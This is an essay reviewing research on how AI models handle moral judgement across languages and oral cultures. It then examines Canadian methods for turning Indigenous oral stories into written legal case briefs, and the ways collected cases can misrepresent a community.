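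The study's last part is relevant to what more text in a language would achieve. The researchers used OLMo-2, a model whose training data is public, and searched that data for phrases in its answers. Nearly all the matching web pages were in the language of the answer, though the share was lower for Chinese and Spanish, at 85% or more. Yet only about 3% of the words in the English answers were copied from the matches, and the explanations in different languages stayed similar in the main analysis. Matching phrases can't show that a page caused an answer, but the result fits the earlier point that training text can include a language without including its speakers' judgements.

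### Trolley problems in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against a simple link between small languages and bad judgements. The researchers tested 19 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, on dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups. The human answers used for comparison come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million responses, and cover the 130 countries with at least 100 participants.

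They summarise the choices in six numbers, each between 0 and 1. One is how often the young are spared rather than the old, and the others cover sex, fitness, social status, the number of lives, and humans against animals. Misalignment is the distance between the model's six numbers and the human ones:

$$\text{misalignment}=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6}(p_i^{\text{human}}-p_i^{\text{model}})^2}$$

It is 0 if they agree exactly and at most √6, or about 2.45. If people spared the young 70% of the time and a model always did, the difference on that number would be 0.3.

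For most models, misalignment had almost no correlation with the number of people who speak a language. English was not among the better languages for Llama 3.1 70B, the best-aligned of them. Its misalignment scores were 0.58 in English, 0.51 in Hindi and 0.68 in Spanish, compared with 0.57 in Maltese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

This counts against the assumption that a smaller language always gets worse answers, but less against the claim about oral communities. The number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text. Luxembourgish, Maltese and Icelandic have few speakers, but all three have schools, newspapers and official use. The test relied on Google Translate to produce the dilemmas in every language, so it could include only languages that Google Translate supported, which excludes most of the world's oral languages. The human answers are national averages, so the model's answers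 in a minority language count as correct if they match the majority's.

The dilemmas also leave out most of what decides ordinary cases. Whether to save a boy or an old man may depend little on local customs, but a dispute between two men over a net depends on who owned it, how they are related and what they have done for each other before. Scores on trolley problems could therefore be similar even if judgments about debts and family duties differ widely.

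### Bribes, permits and the institutions behind a language

A language might affect a model's judgements through the institutions its speakers live with. Where officials routinely demand bribes, people may write about paying one as a regrettable necessity, and a model trained on that writing might become more tolerant of bribery in that language. Powdthavee (2026) tested this idea in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* with six leading models, including Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek. He chose nine languages to cover a wide range of scores for corruption, rule of law and press freedom: Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali.

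In the first of two studies, the models gave 48,128 ratings of how acceptable various actions were. Short invented situations openly described an institutional problem, such as an informal payment to an official for a permit. Ratings did not differ more between languages on these situations than on private matters such as deceiving a friend, and they did not vary with the quality of the institutions.

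Powdthavee suspected that words like these trigger the models' safety training and produce the same cautious answer in every language. For the second study he wrote 15 vignettes that left the state of the institution unclear, 15 that stated it, and nine about private matters. His main prediction was that answers would differ more between languages on the unclear vignettes than on the explicit ones. The results went in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant (p = 0.086, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Answers differed more on the unclear vignettes than on the private ones (p = 0.007), but this was a secondary comparison.

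He also checked whether answers differed more between languages with less similar institutions. Across all nine languages, the correlation was weak (0.16) and not significant. When he removed Chinese, it rose to 0.52 and became significant. He gives reasons for treating Chinese as a special case, including content moderation in DeepSeek, but he thought of removing it only after seeing the results. He says this finding needs a new test.

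A difference in method could also account for part of the secondary result. He used two versions of the explicit and private vignettes in each language, a direct translation and a more natural one, but only direct translations of the unclear vignettes. With only one version, odd wording has more influence on the average, so answers could differ more between languages for reasons unrelated to corruption. The effects are small in any case. On a scale of 1 to 5, the standard deviation between languages was about a third of a point even for the unclear vignette with the most disagreement.

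Two of the unclear vignettes about favouring relatives over better-qualified people had the least disagreement of all. Powdthavee suggests that people's intuitions about nepotism are more stable across cultures. But no people took part in the study, so the result shows only that a model's answers were similar across languages. People in a Bengali village and a Danish town might disagree strongly about giving a nephew a job, even if the models give the same answer in both languages.

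Other researchers compare models' answers with surveys. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) asked models how acceptable people in a given country consider such things as divorce or tax evasion, and compared the answers with national averages from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. GPT-4o and some other newer models matched the surveys much better than older ones. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier generation of small models, whose answers made countries seem far more alike than they really are. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found differences between Western and other language groups, which were smaller in larger models with more varied training data.

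These comparisons show that some models can approximate a country's average survey answers, but not whether they use that information when giving advice. The Australian average also reveals almost nothing about Kabulwarnamyo, whose 50 residents would hardly affect it even if the survey included them all.

### What models know about Igbo culture

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026) avoids more of the confounds than the other studies do. It tests knowledge rather than moral judgement, but people use this kind of knowledge when they judge. The team wrote 296 questions from Igbo community sources, covering family and kinship, funerals, food, festivals, proverbs and etiquette. Native speakers checked every question, and the team changed or dropped any on which they could not agree. The answer key therefore comes from the community, and the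 questions were not adapted from another community's.

Eight models answered in two formats. In the first, they chose from four options, and the wrong ones included Western assumptions and generalisations about Africa as a whole. In the second, they explained the answer in two to four sentences, without options. A native-speaking linguist scored the explanations for 59 of the questions, 1,415 in all.

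On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, scored 97.2% and 26.0%. None of the other models, including one with extra training on African languages, gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time. The multiple-choice scores may be high partly because the wrong options were easy to spot. For example, one proverb teaches that people share resources first with the extended family and then with the smaller household. One wrong option says they divide everything into strictly equal individual portions, in language so extreme that a test-taker could reject it without knowing any proverbs.

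Weak ability in Igbo explains part of the results. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 99.0% of the time when everything was in English and 46.1% when everything was in Igbo, and the two smallest models mostly produced gibberish or repetition in Igbo. But the explanations were already bad in English, and for six of the eight models, the accuracy of their cultural content did not change significantly when the question was in Igbo. Gemini's explanations became more accurate in Igbo, which suggests that it had learned some things from Igbo text that it did not use in English.

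The main weakness is that one linguist scored all the explanations, and judged 93% of the answers to the English questions to be mainly made up. That figure is surprisingly high for models that could pick the right option almost every time, and a second rater might have been less strict. The models tested are also older than the current ones. The study shows that the models lack knowledge, but Uzor and colleagues did not test whether giving a model the missing information would improve its answers.

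Missing knowledge could change a moral judgement. A model that has no information about the proverb on sharing might advise a man to put his wife and children first and let his brothers look after themselves. But it could also give acceptable advice for other reasons, and a model that can explain the proverb might still not apply it. Nobody has measured how often either happens.

### How far the evidence reaches

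None of this research covers communities much like those missing from case collections. Vietnamese counts as low-resource in the Multilingual Moral Reasoning Benchmark, yet it is the national language of a country of about 100 million people, with newspapers, universities and law courts. *One Model, Many Morals* covers six of the world's largest languages. Igbo is a closer match because much of its moral teaching is oral, but it has tens of millions of speakers and trained linguists.

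Four searches of arXiv, the preprint server that carries these studies, found no test of AI moral judgement in a small oral language, and none in which Indigenous people judged the AI's answers. Someone may have published one elsewhere, perhaps in a community's own report. Psychologists have asked people in small-scale societies moral questions, but have not compared their answers with an AI model's.

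Models that do badly in Hindi almost certainly have far weaker language ability in Kunwinjku. That their moral judgement is also far worse is a guess, because the studies have not separated judgement from language ability even in Hindi. The trend across languages may also be the wrong evidence to use. Most Kunwinjku speakers who use a chatbot today would have to do so in English, which models process well, so any remaining problem comes from the model's lack of information about these speakers. The Igbo results in English are therefore a better guide to their situation than the results in Hindi or Vietnamese.

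So far, the evidence shows only that models' moral answers vary with the language of the question and that models lack much knowledge about at least one large, mainly oral tradition. Whether a community's own cases would correct this is unknown.

### An experiment that would settle it

The most direct test would run the same model with and without a community's cases and ask the community which answers were better. Some of the methods needed already exist. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Lalani and colleagues (2025) worked with civil-society organisations and community members in India to test health chatbots, and community feedback influenced the questions, the test design and the scoring. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) recommends combining a small group of participants with a large survey, and suggests that communities could run such audits themselves. A settlement of 50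 people has no such survey, but it could still provide the small group.

The community would first have to want the experiment and set its terms. Suppose it did, and people there agreed to share 100 past disputes. They would set aside 60 as test questions and use the other 40 as cases, making sure that no dispute appeared in both. Speakers would write the questions in whatever language they would use with a phone, which might be the contact language. This would avoid the problem of translated questions, and asking some questions in both languages would show how much of any difference came from the AI system's weak language ability.

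The same model would then answer every question under several conditions:

- with no cases
- with the community's 40 cases in its instructions
- with 40 cases of the same length and format from a different community
- with a plain description of the community's kinship and customs, but no judgements

The third condition is necessary because a model might give better answers to any question after reading 40 thoughtful examples, whoever they came from. The fourth would show whether the judgements add anything to the background an ethnography could provide. Putting the cases in the instructions, instead of training the model on them, would let researchers remove them between conditions and afterwards. If the community ran an open-weight model on its own computer, the cases would never have to leave that computer.

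Community members who had not supplied the cases would judge the answers without knowing which condition produced them. They could read each answer or listen to a recording, and would say whether it was acceptable and why. Using an AI model as the judge would be much cheaper but would defeat the purpose. Uzor and colleagues found that an automated judge agreed closely with their linguist about fluency but hardly at all about cultural accuracy.

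The researchers would also have to measure how much the judges agreed. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities rated AI-written stories, and agreement was good among Hausa raters (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but poor among Xichangana raters (0.33). If people in a community disagreed that much about a quarrel, no single answer would represent the community, and the model could at best describe the disagreement.

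Imagine that judges accept 27 of the 60 answers with no cases, 29 with the other community's cases and 41 with their own. The useful comparison is between the other community's cases and their own. If 15 answers became acceptable with the community's own cases and three stopped being acceptable, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and the gap in case collections would clearly matter. If judges accepted only 30 answers with their own cases, the model would have gained almost nothing from them, and a developer would have little reason to ask for more. If they accepted 55 with no cases, the model would already have been judging much as they did.

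A result from one community would not show whether others would benefit. A Yoruba town with its own newspapers might gain little, while a place like Kabulwarnamyo might gain a lot, or the reverse. Communities that refuse to share cases would not appear in the results, and their reasoning may well differ most from what models have already learned. The experiment also depends on turning 100 disputes into 100 written or recorded cases without losing whatever made the community judge them as it did.

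## Can oral moral reasoning be written as cases?

Legal scholars in Canada have already turned oral stories into written cases to help Indigenous communities use their own law. Their work did not involve AI, but like collecting cases for AI, it required them to extract a situation, a judgement and a set of reasons from each story. Their method, the adapted case brief, borrows the format first-year law students use to summarise court judgments.

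Friedland and Napoleon (2015) explain their method in *Gathering the Threads*. It builds on the work of the legal scholar John Borrows, who had retold single stories as cases. They reason that nobody should expect to learn Indigenous law from one story, just as nobody would try to learn a whole area of Canadian law from one judgment. They therefore look for answers to the same question in many stories and compare what they find. Llewellyn and Hoebel did something similar with Cheyenne trouble cases, but Friedland and Napoleon are looking for principles that people can use today.

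*An Inside Job* (Napoleon and Friedland, 2016) is about Indigenous law, which it describes as a public process of reasoning and not just a matter of belief or morality. Many of its stories are nonetheless about what people owe one another, so they would also be obvious material for a collection of moral cases.

### The Accessing Justice and Reconciliation Project

Napoleon led the project and Friedland coordinated it from 2012 to 2014. The University of Victoria's Indigenous Law Research Unit ran it with the Indigenous Bar Association and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which was investigating Canada's residential schools for Indigenous children. Seven communities from six legal traditions took part: Coast Salish (two communities), Tsilhqot'in, Northern Secwepemc, Cree, Anishinabek and Mi'kmaq. Each had asked to join and already had both a justice or wellness programme and elders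 or other knowledgeable people willing to talk.

The researchers worked in four phases. They began by choosing a specific question, because broad questions about Indigenous justice tend to produce broad answers about harmony and healing that nobody can apply to an actual quarrel. They had planned to study harm both between and within groups, but they found far more material on harm within groups, and the communities were more interested in it. So they asked how each people responded in the past, and responds today, to harm and conflict among its own members.

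In the second phase, student researchers searched published collections for stories that bore on this question, and each student analysed between 20 and 40 of them. In the third, the students combined their analyses into a framework for each legal tradition and revised it after discussing it with people in the partner community. The last phase, applying the results to present-day problems and seeing how well they work, was still incomplete when Friedland and Napoleon wrote, although several groups were developing ways to use the research in child welfare, family law and criminal proceedings.

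The researchers started with published stories because they did not want to arrive unprepared and ask people to describe their law, an approach that can be extractive and tends to produce a list of rules. They also wanted to give people something to criticise. A student who has read 30 Cree stories about harm can ask an elder why two of them end differently. Napoleon and Friedland both found that this preparation made their questions to elders more focused.

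They interviewed people in groups when schedules allowed. They saw law as something people work out together, and thought relying on one elder would suggest that this person had all the right answers. They also hoped group conversations would reduce the effect of power differences within a community.

The interviews changed the findings. In some published Cree stories, people kill a *wetiko*, someone who has become very dangerous to others. When a researcher asked about these stories, an elder who practises traditional medicine said that only an ignorant person without compassion would kill a *wetiko*, and that the right response was to try to heal the person, because "these are our family members". Friedland and Napoleon include both responses, describing healing as the one people preferred and incapacitation as a historical response to extreme and continuing harm. A developer who worked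 only from the published stories could easily have recorded the killing as the precedent.

### The five parts of a brief

The students analysed each story under five headings:

- **Issue:** the main human problem in the story, put as a question
- **Facts:** the facts that matter to that issue
- **Decision:** whatever resolves the problem, whether or not anyone clearly decides it
- **Reason:** the explanation for the decision, stated or inferred
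- **Bracket:** anything the reader does not understand or is bothered by, set aside for the time being

Almost all the students had trouble identifying the decision. A court judgment normally makes clear what the judge decided, but the characters in a story may try several things that fail before one works. Students often listed every choice anyone made, including those that made the problem worse.

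Reasons were also hard to identify, because many stories give none. The students had to infer them, assuming that the people in the story were reasonable and had some reason for what they did. This assumption stops an outsider from dismissing an unfamiliar decision as mere custom, but it also requires the student to find a reason, and an outsider may find the wrong one.

The bracket lets a reader keep reading past a talking animal or a return from the dead without explaining it away. Friedland and Napoleon credit the idea to Rebecca Johnson, a law professor at the University of Victoria. She suggested that students of Canadian law set aside premises they disagreed with until they had understood the rest.

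### A worked example: "The Wife Killer"

Johnson later tried the method with her colleague Lori Groft on stories from the Western Inuit, or Inupiaq. *Learning Indigenous Law* (Johnson and Groft, 2017) includes their brief of "The Wife Killer", as told by the Inupiaq elder Nora Paniikaaluk Norton and printed in Wanni Anderson's collection *The Dall Sheep Dinner Guest* (2005). Neither Johnson nor Groft is Inuit, and they had no partner community. They wanted to find out how much outsiders could learn from published stories alone.

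In Norton's story, a good hunter from Point Hope, Alaska, takes his wife away for the summer caribou hunt and comes home in the autumn without her, weeping. He remarries, and the same thing happens. His third wife works hard all summer drying meat and preparing hides. On the morning they are due to leave, he persuades her to walk up a hill, where he has used rotting meat to fill a pit with maggots. She pleads, runs and struggles until her strength gives out, and he drops her into the pit.

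Her family believe she died of an illness and take him into their home. One night, while her mother is sewing clothes from the hides, the dead woman comes back. She tells the family what he did to her and to his earlier wives. He denies it. Her two brothers kill him on the spot, and afterwards they feel bad because murder was what he had done to their sister.

| Part of the brief | What Johnson and Groft put there | Status |
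|---|---|---|
| Issue | How should a woman respond to someone who is trying to kill her? How should a family respond to someone who has killed a relative? | Chosen by the readers |
| Facts | The missing wives, the pit, the woman's attempts to save herself, the husband's false grief, her testimony and his denial | Stated |
| Decision | She resists, then returns to tell her family. Her brothers kill her husband. | Stated |
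| Reason | She wanted her family to know the facts. | Stated |
| Reason | The brothers had a right and an obligation to respond, and the husband was a danger to other women. | Inferred |
| Bracket | How to understand her return from the dead; whether her obedience made it harder to escape; whether the village should have asked about the missing wives | Set aside |

The brothers' reasons would matter most to anyone using the story as a precedent, and they are mostly inferred. Norton says the brothers felt bad, but Johnson and Groft can read this in two ways. The brothers may have felt bad because killing went against how they normally behaved, though they thought this situation required it, or because, once it was over, they had time to think about what their sister had suffered.

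Even some of the facts were uncertain. Johnson and Groft did not know two things that an Inupiaq listener might know immediately: whether it mattered that the mother was sewing her daughter's hides when the daughter returned, and whether a death during the caribou season would normally have aroused suspicion.

Johnson and Groft later returned to some of the questions they had set aside. After reading other stories in which souls return in new bodies, they became more inclined to treat the woman's return as a real possibility within the story's world. They then wondered whether she had a duty to warn her family about a man who was killing women.

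### Combining the briefs

In the Canadian project, the students sorted what they had learned from their briefs under five further headings:

- **Legal processes:** who has the authority to decide, and what steps they must follow
- **Responses and resolutions:** the principles that govern what people do about harm and conflict
- **Obligations:** what individuals and groups ought to do
- **Rights:** what people can expect from others, in both treatment and procedure
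- **Underlying principles:** recurring themes that do not fit elsewhere

Each synthesis came with a primer on the society and a preliminary theory of how its law works. After the community visits, the syntheses were 30 to 70 pages long. Every statement had a source, such as a story, a song or an elder, so that anyone who disagreed could check it.

Comparing sources lets a reader separate a principle from how it was applied on one occasion. Secwepemc stories and elders both described confronting wrongdoers in public. In the 1940s, the chief and a tribunal did this in front of a crowd. More recently, the community severely reprimanded a man at a public meeting for hunting too much. But when young people were using drugs and alcohol, a medicine person spoke about the problem at a large gathering without naming anyone. An AI system with only the hunting case might recommend publicly reprimanding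 a teenager for using drugs.

Some of the syntheses had headings with nothing under them. Friedland and Napoleon could not always tell whether colonialism had damaged that part of the law or whether people took it so much for granted that they never explained it. Silence can also be deliberate. In one community, a young man asked two female elders what part female elders would play in a decision. They ignored the question twice, which in a transcript would look like a question with no answer. Friedland and Napoleon wonder whether the women thought the question assumed that elders are normally men.

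Johnson and Groft wrote a much longer synthesis, 160 pages from about 50 stories, under slightly different headings. Their synthesis makes "The Wife Killer" look less like a simple precedent for revenge. They cite it and six other stories for the statement that people may respond to harm with punishment or by inflicting an equal harm, but they cite 19 stories for a right to have harm acknowledged and another 19 for the need to investigate before responding. Characters often die in these stories, but Johnson and Groft came to doubt that killing was meant as the main response.

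These counts depend on how the two women sorted the stories, and the stories are not all independent. "The Wife Killer" is one of at least five published versions of the same tale, three of which are among the 19 stories cited for investigation. A developer who counted each version as a separate precedent would overstate the support for a principle.

Discarding the extra versions would also be a mistake. In Edna Hunnicutt's "Lake of Worms", the newest wife's brothers wonder why her husband keeps losing his wives, and they rescue her in time. Reading the two versions together led Johnson and Groft back to a question they had set aside, what a village owes women at risk. They acknowledge that their situation influenced this reading, since they live in coastal British Columbia and were thinking about a serial killer and about missing and murdered Indigenous women. Inupiaq readers might have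 started with a different question.

They also worried about language. They consulted published lists with Inuit terms for the values behind the stories, but some came from Alaska and others from Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic, so the synthesis may blend the ideas of different Inuit peoples.

### The Tsilhqot'in critique

Hanna (2020), a law professor at Victoria with about ten years of research among the Tsilhqot'in of British Columbia, teaches the adapted case brief method and is also its most detailed critic. In *Going Circular*, he finds the method useful for introducing new law students to Indigenous law but thinks researchers should move beyond it. His main concern is that anyone who reads a story with a single question in mind filters out whatever does not answer it.

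He demonstrates this with a published Tsilhqot'in story, "The Blind Man who was cured by the Loon". A blind man goes hunting with his wife, who aims his arrows for him. They shoot a caribou, but she tells him he missed and leaves him in the forest. He follows a loon's call to a lake, where the loon restores his sight in exchange for his shell necklace. He returns to camp, kills his wife and burns her body with the caribou.

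A student might frame the issue as how to respond when someone betrays and abandons a person who depends on them. The brief would then produce the principle that a husband may kill a wife who does this, which Hanna considers inaccurate and dangerous to women. He briefs the story again, this time asking how to respond to being stranded alone. In this version, the man's important decision is to ask for help, and the main principles concern reciprocity. The loon helps him, he keeps his promise, and people have a continuing obligation to look after loons and the water they live on.

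The elders whom Hanna interviewed also concentrated on the loon. They did not accept that the man was right to kill his wife. When Hanna pressed them, they said that the couple separated, suffered apart and eventually got back together. The word "killed" in the English text may have caused some of the confusion. An anthropologist who worked with the Tsilhqot'in in the 1950s reported that they tended to count any unexplained disappearance as murder. Hanna suggests that "killing" in a story could mean that someone left the community or lost their standing as a hunter.

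A reasonable translation can still mislead. In a Tsilhqot'in land case, a historian described the gifts that travellers gave in return for safe passage as a toll, or as rent if they stayed. Hanna accepts this as a fair translation into terms a Canadian court would understand, but he thinks the Tsilhqot'in may have seen the gifts as the beginning of a relationship. This matters in practice, because a guest may still owe something after giving a gift, unlike a tenant who has paid the rent.

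Hanna's alternative is to learn the law slowly, from many sources and on the land. Elder Gilbert Solomon told him about a cousin who had heard that a certain rock above a river would come back if anyone rolled it in. The cousin tried it twice, each time found the rock back the next day, and drowned not long afterwards. Hanna could not work out what the story meant, so he left it alone. Later, sitting by Chilco Lake, he thought about "Raven and the Salmon", in which Raven angrily throws a dried salmon outside and all his other salmon come to life and return to the river. He remembered someone telling him not to throw rocks into the lake. He concluded that the stories shared a prohibition on causing unnecessary disturbance, which would also protect salmon spawning beds.

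Like the Apache tales that Basso recorded, these stories became clearer to a listener who was near the right place and already knew something about it. Hanna's conclusion is hard to check, and he grants that accuracy remains a problem. He found support in a chief's court testimony that the Tsilhqot'in had laws against creating a disturbance, but the chief was talking about disturbances in a community, so the testimony is only modest evidence for a rule about rocks and lakes.

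The loon example is a strong warning against careless briefing, but Hanna used the same template to reach the interpretation he preferred. He says that he is not discrediting the method, and that a researcher needs enough knowledge to choose the right starting point. As a safeguard, the students in Friedland and Napoleon's project took their drafts to the communities. The elders who rejected a husband's right to kill his wife gave Hanna the same kind of check that the Cree elder gave that project. The criticism applies more strongly to Johnson and Groft, who had no partner community to tell them how Norton's audience would have understood the killing.

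Hanna also discusses a more radical objection from Aaron Mills, an Anishinaabe legal scholar. Mills argues that Indigenous and liberal legal systems rest on different logics, and that people cannot translate ideas between logics as they can within one. If he is right, even a brief that elders had approved could mislead a reader who had not learned the worldview behind it. Hanna thinks some understanding is possible before a reader has learned that worldview. Every society has rules about marriage, for example, so people can begin with what they share and learn the differences through relationships. This seems plausible for simple questions about harm or promises, but less so for questions that depend on how people understand loons, spirits or the dead.

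### Whether a brief fixes a story's meaning

Friedland and Napoleon take the risk of distortion seriously, but they deny that a brief reduces a story to one answer. They compare stories to court judgments. One Canadian legal digest lists *Delgamuukw v British Columbia* (1997), a famous land claim, under 31 subjects, from civil procedure to Aboriginal title. One lawyer can cite it on procedure and another on land. In the same way, people can bring many questions to one story and should expect more than one interpretation.

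Napoleon and Friedland also think excessive caution does harm. If scholars never work with Indigenous law in detail for fear of distorting it, people may go on believing that there was no Indigenous legal thought to study. Meanwhile, communities with urgent problems will use state law because it is the only law they can readily consult. Napoleon and Friedland present the brief as a supplement to older ways of teaching.

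The comparison with *Delgamuukw* holds as long as people keep debating the interpretation. Lawyers can reread the judgment, challenge one another's interpretations and persuade a court to change its approach. Friedland and Napoleon accept that stories need the same continued debate, and say that interpretation must be collective and answerable to the story's legal tradition. If nobody rereads a brief, its interpretation could therefore become fixed in practice, even though the writer meant it to be provisional.

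### Oral history in court

*Delgamuukw* also changed how Canadian courts treat oral history. The hereditary chiefs of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en claimed a large area of British Columbia, and their evidence included the *adaawk*, formal oral histories that the Gitksan own collectively. The trial judge gave these histories no independent weight, partly because only the communities knew them. This approach would have made it very hard for a people without written records to prove its connection to its land. The Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial and held that judges must adapt the rules of evidence to put oral history on an equal footing with historical documents.

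A judge can accept an oral history as evidence of who lived in a valley without using any principle in it to decide the case. Napoleon and Friedland wrote in 2016 that they had not yet seen oral histories enter the reasoning of Canadian judgments. They often tell an anecdote about a school principal in a northern Alberta Cree community. Three elders came to a school board meeting, and each told a story. The principal thanked them and was about to move on when a board member explained that the elders had just raised serious concerns about his behaviour.

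The trial judge in the Tsilhqot'in land case went somewhat further in 2007, accepting that Tsilhqot'in stories contained rules of conduct. This was a finding about the Tsilhqot'in, and the judge did not use their rules to settle the dispute. When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2014, the chief justice warned against forcing Indigenous practices into "the square boxes of common law concepts".

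An AI developer could stop at the same point as the courts. A system might search a set of Cree stories and accurately report what happens in each one, yet base its advice entirely on principles from elsewhere.

### From a brief to a repository entry

Much of a brief would fit into a case repository. The issue corresponds to the user's question, the relevant facts to the key dimensions that lawyers identified in the Washington process, and the decision to the judgement. A developer could add fields for the reasons, the storyteller's name, the source and other versions of the story. They could also label each reason to show whether someone stated it or a reader inferred it. This would improve on a bare verdict, because the system could give less weight to an outsider's guess.

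The bracketed question reminds a student to come back to it after reading or asking more, but it would be harder for a language model to use. A model drawing on the entry would have to answer the user straight away, and might ignore the question or fill the gap with whatever its training text made likely. The developer could instruct it to tell users about open questions, but someone would still have to look into them and update the entry.

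Synthetic cases present a more specific problem. At some of the Canadian workshops, people imagined the stories with the main characters' genders switched and discussed whether they still worked, which led to conversations about power and sexism. A language model could make the same change in seconds, but by default it would leave the rest of the plot alone. In the loon story, a cured blind woman would then kill her husband. Elder Marie Dick told Hanna a version in which the blind person is a woman, but she leaves her husband instead of killing him. A developer could not have predicted this change in the outcome from the published text.

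People can still debate cases while they are building a repository. A community could hold workshops with its elders, as the Washington researchers did with lawyers. But once the system is running, it selects a precedent, matches the facts and applies the result, usually with only the user present. At a family meeting, an aunt could object that the story is about a different kind of debt. A user from outside the community would not know to object, and even one from inside it might not see which case the system had relied on.

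Some of the benefit of a brief comes from writing it. Johnson and Groft found that briefing was more useful for making them think about each story than for condensing it, and that they noticed more when they worked together. When Friedland interviewed Cree elders, one told her about an animal that had spoken and asked whether she believed him. He laughed at her evasive answer and asked again. Another elder described a current situation in the community and asked whether it fitted what they had been discussing. To answer, Friedland had to apply what she had learned, which let the elder see whether she had understood. Someone who reads the finished brief gets the conclusions without having their understanding tested in this way.

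A developer might therefore have a language model write the briefs. It could quickly fill in the five headings for every published Inupiaq story, and could probably summarise the events well. It would be less reliable on the reasons that the stories leave unstated. Johnson and Groft could say where they were unsure and how their own lives had influenced their interpretation, whereas a model's brief may present an inference about the brothers' duty as confidently as the number of brothers.

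A system could also give users a story instead of a verdict. According to Hanna, an elder may choose a story to help someone with a problem, and the person may think about it for days or even months. Suppose the woman with her late brother's loan received a story that her community had chosen to publish, in two versions, along with the questions its own readers had not settled. She would have to work out how it applied to her. This would be closer to how people use such stories. But it would not tell her whether to pay the cousin, and she would still need someone to talk it over with.

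## How a collected case comes to misrepresent its community

After a community agrees to share a story, other people have to turn it into something an AI system can use. A collector asks for a judgement, a translator puts the story into English, and an editor removes the names. A language model may write variants, which crowd workers rate, and software then picks a case when a user asks a question. Each step can change the case, even if everyone works carefully.

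Suppose a village depends on one well. A young man tips in a powder that he thinks will clean the water, but it is insecticide, and several people fall ill. His relatives give goats to the families of the sick. People accept that he made an honest mistake, but they still think his relatives owed the goats. An elder tells this story to a collector who is building a case repository.

### Asking for a judgement

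The collector may ask the elder to rate the young man's act on a scale, because software can compare judgements more easily in a standard form. Researchers who study morality across societies often use such scales too. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, asked whether people everywhere judge an act partly by the reasons behind it. They told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. One story was about a man who poisoned a village's water.

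Eight of the societies were small in scale: the Hadza and Himba in Africa, the Shuar and Tsimane in South America, the Martu in Australia, and the Karo Batak, Sursurunga and Yasawa in Asia and the Pacific. Their ways of living range from hunting and gathering to herding and fishing (Medical Xpress, 2016). The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a farming community in Europe.

Each participant heard four stories about hitting someone, poisoning the water, taking another person's bag and eating a forbidden food. One story described the act as deliberate and another as an accident. The other two did not mention intention, but gave the person either a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants then rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him.

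Across all ten societies, a deliberate act or one with a motive had about five times the odds of being judged one point more harshly. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft and by 7 for the poisoned water, but by only 1.5 for forbidden food, which was not quite statistically significant. Intent made the most difference in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji.

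Another set of stories tested excuses for hitting someone. People in every society were more lenient if the man had acted in self-defence or had needed to get past someone to put out a fire. People in Los Angeles were also much more lenient if he was mentally ill or had mistaken play for a real fight, but people on Yasawa accepted neither excuse.

If the collector used the same questions, the elder might well choose the middle of each scale, because he thinks the young man did something serious but is not a bad person. The repository would then contain a neutral judgement and no mention of the goats.

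### The dispute over Yasawa

In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (Cognition and Culture), the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the Yasawa answers reveal much about intentions. Yasawans had given nearly the same mild rating to every act, deliberate or not. Sperber suggests they may simply have thought they were supposed to point to the middle of the scale. He also doubts that "bad" and "punishment" each have similar enough meanings across ten languages to make the numbers comparable.

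He also complains that the stories took too little account of local life. The thief and the victim in the theft story are strangers, but nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Earlier research had found that Yasawans think it more acceptable to steal from an expensive tourist resort than from someone in the village.

Replying in the comments, Barrett conceded that "some, much, or all" of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories. His team had chosen to compare many societies instead of explaining one in depth, and an experienced ethnographer had run the study at each site. He was still fairly confident that people had been making moral judgements, because those who called an act very bad also thought the person deserved punishment and a worse reputation. People who call a piece of tuna bad don't want to punish it. Another commenter, Thom Scott-Phillips, asked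 whether Barrett was trying to have it both ways, since the paper's headline was about moral judgement, not interpretation.

The agreement between the three ratings does not answer Sperber's point about Yasawa, because someone who points to the middle every time also gives three matching answers. The stories about excuses are better evidence. Yasawans judged self-defence more leniently than an unprovoked attack, so they cannot have been giving the same answer to everything. The exchange does not settle why intent seemed to matter so little to them. They may have thought it irrelevant to these acts or improper to guess at. Ethnographers have reported norms in this part of the Pacific against speculating about other people's reasons.

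*Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, by McNamara, Willard and colleagues, studied Yasawa more closely. It added stories in which someone tries to do harm and fails, so that these failed attempts could be compared with accidents. The participants were 151 Yasawans, 561 Canadians and Americans, and 219 Indo-Fijians, who are descended from Indian labourers and have no norm against discussing other people's thoughts. The table shows how bad each group rated an act compared with an accident. A minus sign means a harsher rating.

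| Group | Failed attempt | Successful deliberate act |
|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | +0.20 | −0.29 |
| Indo-Fijians | −0.85 | −1.36 |
| Canadians and Americans | −0.50 | −0.66 |

Yasawans judged a deliberate harm more harshly than an accident, so intent did count, but they also judged an accident slightly more harshly than a failed attempt. The other two groups judged the failed attempt more harshly than the accident. McNamara and colleagues warn that ratings like these cannot rule out differences in how groups use a scale, but a preference for the middle of the scale would shrink the differences, not reverse them. The reversal is small and only just significant (p = 0.04).

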